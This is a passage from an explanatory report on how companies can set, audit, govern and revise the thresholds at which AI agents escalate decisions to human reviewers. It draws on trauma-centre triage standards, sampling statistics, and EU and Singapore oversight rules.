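| Misses in the routine group | 600 | 0 | 0 to 35 a day | Auditors find any |
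| Planted cases the agent escalated | 300 | 285 (95%) | 92% to 97% | It keeps 23 or more |
| Planted errors the reviewers caught | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50% to 70% | They catch 50 or fewer |

The 2,400 audit reviews take 200 hours and cost $12,000, which adds about 18% to the $65,700 the company spends reviewing escalations. If an error costs $100, an agent that misses 144 cases a day instead of 15 costs an extra $387,000 a month. This audit would almost certainly detect that difference.

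The sheet is least reliable for detecting small changes in routine decisions. If a new problem added 15 misses a day to that group and doubled the total, auditors would have about a 28% chance of finding none of them in a month. The company should therefore keep a running total for the routine group as well as the monthly result, and restart the running total whenever the model changes.

If the agent breaches a fixed rule, the software that should have made the breach impossible needs immediate repair. If any other measure passes its limit, the first step is to read a second sample of the same kind, because even when the agent is exactly on target, chance alone will push at least one measure past its limit in about one month in five.

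Changing the threshold after one bad case can make matters worse. In Trauma System News' *Beyond the Cribari Grid* (2015), the surgeon David Kashmer describes a trauma centre that rewrote its triage rules after failing to call the team for one elderly patient. Over-triage rose as expected, but so did under-triage, partly because the new rules were so complicated. He recommends deciding in advance how many cases to collect before judging a change:

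cases needed = p × (1 − p) × (2 / d)²

Here p is the current error rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. A centre with 4% under-triage needs 384 cases to detect a change of two percentage points, which takes about three months at 125 cases a month. The company would need about 2,550 random reviews to detect a doubling of the agent's target miss rate, from 0.16% to 0.31% of non-escalated decisions. Even then it would have only about an even chance of detecting the change, because the formula does not allow for an unlucky sample.

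## Who sets the threshold, who checks it and when it changes

An audit can show that an escalation threshold is wrong, but somebody needs the authority to change it. In American trauma care, each hospital reviews its own triage, and outside inspectors check that it does so properly.

### How trauma care governs triage

The American College of Surgeons publishes standards for trauma centres and sends teams to check hospitals against them. Government agencies then decide which hospitals to designate as trauma centres. The 2022 standards, revised in July 2025, still apply. The College released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect a year later.

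Every trauma centre must include eight criteria in its rules for calling the full trauma team, and it may add others. Seven of the eight describe the patient, such as a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen. The eighth is the emergency physician's discretion.

Each centre must also run a performance-improvement programme to find mistakes in care and check whether attempts to fix them worked. Staff must review whether ambulance crews followed the regional triage criteria, whether the hospital followed its own rules for calling the team, and the "over and under triage rates" of those rules. They also review every death and decide whether care could have been better. The centre must then tell ambulance services how accurate their triage was, since crews may not otherwise learn what happened to their patients.

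The visiting team may include surgeons, nurses and other specialists. They read patients' records, interview staff and ask what the hospital did about problems in its latest comparison with other centres. The result depends on how many standards the hospital fails and how serious they are:

| Result of the visit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Meets every standard | Verified for three years |
| Fails one to three less critical standards | Verified for one year |
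| Fails any critical standard, or more than three others | Not verified |

A hospital that fails any standard can have a follow-up review. According to the American College of Surgeons' *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As*, it must have fixed every failure by then.

The 2022 standards on calling the team, improving performance and giving feedback to ambulance crews set no maximum rate for under-triage or over-triage. The limits of 5% and 35% come from the 2014 manual, and the college tells hospitals to use the 2022 edition alone. A hospital with under-triage above 5% could therefore pass verification if it measures the rate, reviews the cases and acts on what it finds. This is realistic because few trauma systems meet the 5% limit, but it means that verification does not prove a hospital has a low error rate.

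### Who does what

A company can divide the work in a similar way. The last column is a suggestion for the agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day.

| Job | In a trauma centre | For the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price the two errors | Nobody does this formally | Finance staff price reviews; people who deal with customers' losses price errors |
| Own the threshold | Trauma medical director | One named manager |
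| Audit the results | Improvement staff and visiting reviewers | Auditors who do not report to that manager, and an outside reviewer |
| Stop the work | Hospital, with the trauma surgeon's agreement | Any reviewer on duty |

The trauma medical director has the authority to enforce policies, fix problems across departments and help decide which doctors treat trauma patients. The owner of an agent's threshold needs similar powers. A manager who can change the threshold but not the number of reviewers can reduce missed cases only by giving the same staff more work.

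The medical director also oversees the improvement programme, so they partly review their own decisions. Outside inspections help correct for this. A company that nobody inspects needs a clearer separation between the manager responsible for the threshold and the people who audit it.

Audits also need staff. The college requires at least one full-time improvement post once a centre records more than 1,000 patients a year. It leaves any further posts to the hospital, so a hospital with 4,000 patients a year does not automatically need four. The monthly audit of the example agent takes 200 hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

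A trauma centre that runs out of beds or surgeons can divert ambulances to other hospitals. A trauma surgeon must agree, the hospital must log the reason and duration, and a committee must review every diversion. Diversions may not total more than 400 hours a year, or about 4.6% of the time.

Logging and reviewing every stoppage would work for an agent too, but stopping an agent should be easier than stopping a trauma centre. A single reviewer who sees a run of fraudulent payments should be able to pause all payments immediately, without asking a manager whose targets depend on the agent's output. Both the threshold's owner and an auditor should have to agree before the agent restarts. The company has to decide in advance who will handle the work while the agent is stopped.

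### Conflicts of interest

The people who influence a threshold don't share its costs equally. Suppose a mistake costs $100, with $20 falling on the company and $80 on the customer. If a review costs $5, the agent should escalate when the chance of error is above 5% (5 / 100). If the company counts only its own loss, it will set the threshold at 25% (5 / 20), and the agent will act alone even when it has almost a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

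An agent's developer has a reason to favour fewer escalations, because an agent that works for hours without interruption is easier to sell. The developer may also benefit if the agent asks for approval too often, since it can then blame a mistake on the person who approved the action. But the developer usually knows most about how the model fails, so the company using the agent can't leave the developer out of setting the threshold.

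A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem. If a company changes another provider's system so much that the company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

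If a manager judges reviewers by how many cases they finish, the quickest way for them to do well is to approve everything. If they expect blame for any mistake they approve, they may refuse too much. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions will matter. But the company decides how many cases a reviewer gets, so if it sends someone 200 cases a day when its own limit is 50, it should take responsibility for what that person misses.

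Customers want decisions to be both correct and quick, so more escalation is not always in their interest. A man waiting for a refund gains nothing from a needless two-day review. Customers rarely have any say in the threshold, although a company could consult some of them about the cost of errors, as the English researchers consulted public representatives about the definition of major trauma. The company also needs to give customers a way to challenge decisions, which would help auditors find cases that should have been escalated.

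Under the college's trauma care standards, a decision to transfer a patient "must be based solely on the needs of the patient", regardless of insurance, which rules out one conflict of interest. A company could similarly require that a customer's value to the business not affect whether a human looks at the case.

### What law and official guidance require

Two articles of the EU AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendment postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. They would probably cover the loan agent described at the start, but probably not an agent that handles refunds and late fees.

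Many systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that replaces the model inside an exempt agent may therefore bring the agent under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities will have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

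Article 26 requires companies and public bodies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also suspend the system if it presents a risk, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

Neither article sets a maximum error rate or limits how many cases a reviewer may handle. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* expressly preserves a company's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight. A regulator could still argue that a person reviewing 500 cases a day cannot oversee a system "effectively" or lacks the necessary support, but it would have no numerical limit in the law to cite.

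Companies may also find it hard to prove that their oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many assume an organisation chart is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for review, but not whether that person notices mistakes. Records of reviewers' workloads and the planted errors they caught would be much better evidence.

EU law already requires companies to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems, although they need not guarantee a particular level. The EU's data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention in some important decisions made entirely by machine, such as the refusal of an online loan. That right helps people who challenge a decision, but mistakes that nobody challenges can still go undetected.

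Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, from IMDA, recommends human approval at important checkpoints. It also advises companies to divide responsibility clearly among the people and organisations involved, and to check regularly that human oversight still works. It doesn't set an error rate or a limit on reviewers' workload either, so a company in Singapore or the EU has to choose both numbers itself unless a contract or another law sets them.

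### Loosening oversight in stages

A company with a new agent has few past cases from which to set a threshold. One solution is to start with a human approving everything and relax the checks as evidence accumulates. For example, an AI system that prescribes acne treatments could go through three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
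2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

If the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, a wrong choice will do limited harm at every stage, including the last, when physicians do not review most prescriptions.

After a hundred prescriptions without an error, the system's true error rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. But an agent with a substantial error rate could still complete a run without errors, as the next table shows.

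| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |

These figures hold only if physicians notice every error. If they notice only 60%, a run of 100 with no noticed errors is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

A clean run shows even less about how reliably the system recognises cases that need a physician's decision. If 3% of patients needed one, as in the running example, the first 100 would include about three of them. Even if the system recognised all three, its sensitivity could be as low as 37%. With 500 patients, recognising all of the roughly 15 such cases would raise that lower limit only to 82%.

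The weekly sample serves a different purpose, which is to detect changes. If a new fault affected 5% of prescriptions, a sample of 20 would miss it about one week in three. That would be adequate for a mild cream, where a few weeks' delay does little harm, but the sample would be too small for a drug with dangerous side effects.

A busy agent would also get through these stages much too fast. Over an eight-hour day, the example agent makes 100 decisions in about five minutes and 500 in 24 minutes. It could reach the last stage before it had seen a weekend, a month-end or a single case of fraud. A company should therefore require a minimum period and a result as well as a number of cases. For small refunds, the stages could look like this:

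| Stage | Human review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A clerk approves every refund | At least two weeks, and 300 decisions in a row without a serious error |
| Checking afterwards | The agent acts, and a clerk checks every refund the same day | At least a month, and no more than 4 misses among 181 cases that needed a human |
| Normal operation | The triggers choose which cases to escalate, and auditors sample the rest | None, but a poor audit result moves the agent back a stage |

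In the first two stages the triggers run silently, so the company can see which cases they would have escalated. With four misses in 181 cases that needed escalation, the company could be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95%. It could get the same assurance from 59 such cases with no misses, but an agent with a true sensitivity of 99% would fail that smaller test 45% of the time and the larger one only about 4% of the time.

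If 3% of refunds need a human, finding 181 such cases means reading about 6,000 refunds, which would cost about $30,000. Planted cases would reduce the cost, but they cover only the mistakes the company has thought of. Payments to new bank details should stay at the approval stage, because no affordable number of clean cases could rule out a rare but very costly fraud.

### When to reopen a threshold

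A threshold that was right when it was set can become wrong within months. The company should list in advance the events that require a review, so that nobody has to argue for each one. The figures below are illustrative.

| Event | What to check | What to do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new version | Calibration, and the planted cases again | Keep the old version, or approve every action |
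| New kind of case | A labelled sample of those cases | A human decides all of them |
| Reviewers leave, or reviews take 20% longer | Hours of work against hours available, and errors caught | Give the agent less work |
| Audit results drift | A second sample, and the total over several months | Lower the threshold if staff have time |
| One group has a worse miss rate | Matched planted cases for that group | Lower the threshold for the affected cases |

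A new model may escalate different cases even if it is more accurate than the old one, because two models from the same family can act at confidence levels 25 percentage points apart. The company should run the new model on recent cases without letting it act, then compare its escalations with the old model's.

Drift is easy to miss if auditors look at one month at a time. Suppose each monthly audit includes 300 planted cases that the agent should escalate, and over four months it fails to escalate 15, 18, 20 and then 22 of them. Each result is below the monthly limit of 23. But the total is 75 out of 1,200, and an agent with a steady 5% miss rate would miss at least that many only about 3% of the time. The upward trend is a further reason to investigate.

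A low overall miss rate can also hide a high rate for one group of customers. Suppose 30 of the 300 cases that need a human each day come from customers who write in Spanish. The agent misses 6 of these and 9 of the other 270. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but the rate is 20% for the Spanish cases and 3.3% for the rest. A monthly audit finds too few misses to reveal this reliably. Planting the same 100 cases in both languages would make a gap this large obvious.

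Lowering the threshold for messages in Spanish would reduce the misses, but those customers would wait longer for decisions. It would be better to find out why the agent does worse in Spanish and fix the cause. The agent may be mistranslating complaints, for example.

Lowering a threshold, which sends more cases to reviewers, should be easier than raising it. The manager who owns the threshold could lower it alone and immediately but would need an auditor's agreement to raise it. When reviewers have no spare time, though, giving the agent less work is safer than lowering the threshold.

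For each change, the company should record the old threshold, the new one, the reason and the result it expects, so that auditors can later check whether the change worked as predicted. The American College of Surgeons' *Standards Resources Repository* does something similar, providing a list of changes with every new version of its standards.

Performance can also decline without any of these events, as it did in Ontario, where under-triage began to rise again after new rules had reduced it. The college requires trauma centres to review their clinical guidelines at least every three years. An agent changes much faster, so a review every three months would be better, even if no audit has found a problem.

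### Common benchmarks or local ones

If every company must use the same threshold, outsiders can compare companies more easily, and no company can quietly choose a lenient one. But the right threshold depends on the costs of errors and reviews, which differ between companies. A single threshold would be too strict for a shop that refunds $10 purchases or too loose for a bank that moves people's savings.

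Raw error rates can also mislead when companies handle different mixes of cases. Suppose two companies use the same agent, which misses 2% of simple cases that need a human and 10% of complicated ones. If 80% of the cases that need a human are simple at the first company and 20% at the second, their miss rates will be 3.6% and 8.4%. The second company's rate is more than twice as high, even though the agent misses the same share of each type of case at both.

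Trauma centres deal with this through risk-adjusted benchmarking, which compares each hospital's results with those expected for patients like its own. The same calculation for an agent is

adjusted result = misses found / misses expected for that mix of cases

Both companies would score 1. A score of 1.5 would mean 50% more misses than expected. The college requires every trauma centre to join a benchmarking programme like this and use the results to look for improvements. For agents, the comparison would work only if companies agreed on what counts as a miss and how to classify cases. At 38 American trauma centres, the choice of measuring tool alone changed the measured under-triage rate from 17% to below 4%.

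Trauma care combines common and local rules. The eight criteria for calling the full team are the same everywhere, and at the two highest levels of trauma centre a surgeon must reach the patient within 15 minutes in at least 80% of those calls. For less urgent calls, each hospital sets its own response time and must meet it. States can set stricter standards. According to the Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation's *Adult Levels I, II & III Standards of Accreditation* (2026), state law requires Pennsylvania's standards to be at least as strict as the college's, with few exceptions.

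The same division would suit agents. Companies in one industry could share definitions, test cases and a short list of actions that always need human approval, such as a first payment to new bank details. They could also agree on a maximum miss rate for irreversible harm to customers. Each company would set its other thresholds from its own costs and publish those thresholds with its audit results. If a bank tolerated more missed errors than its competitors, clients could then see whether it had a good reason.
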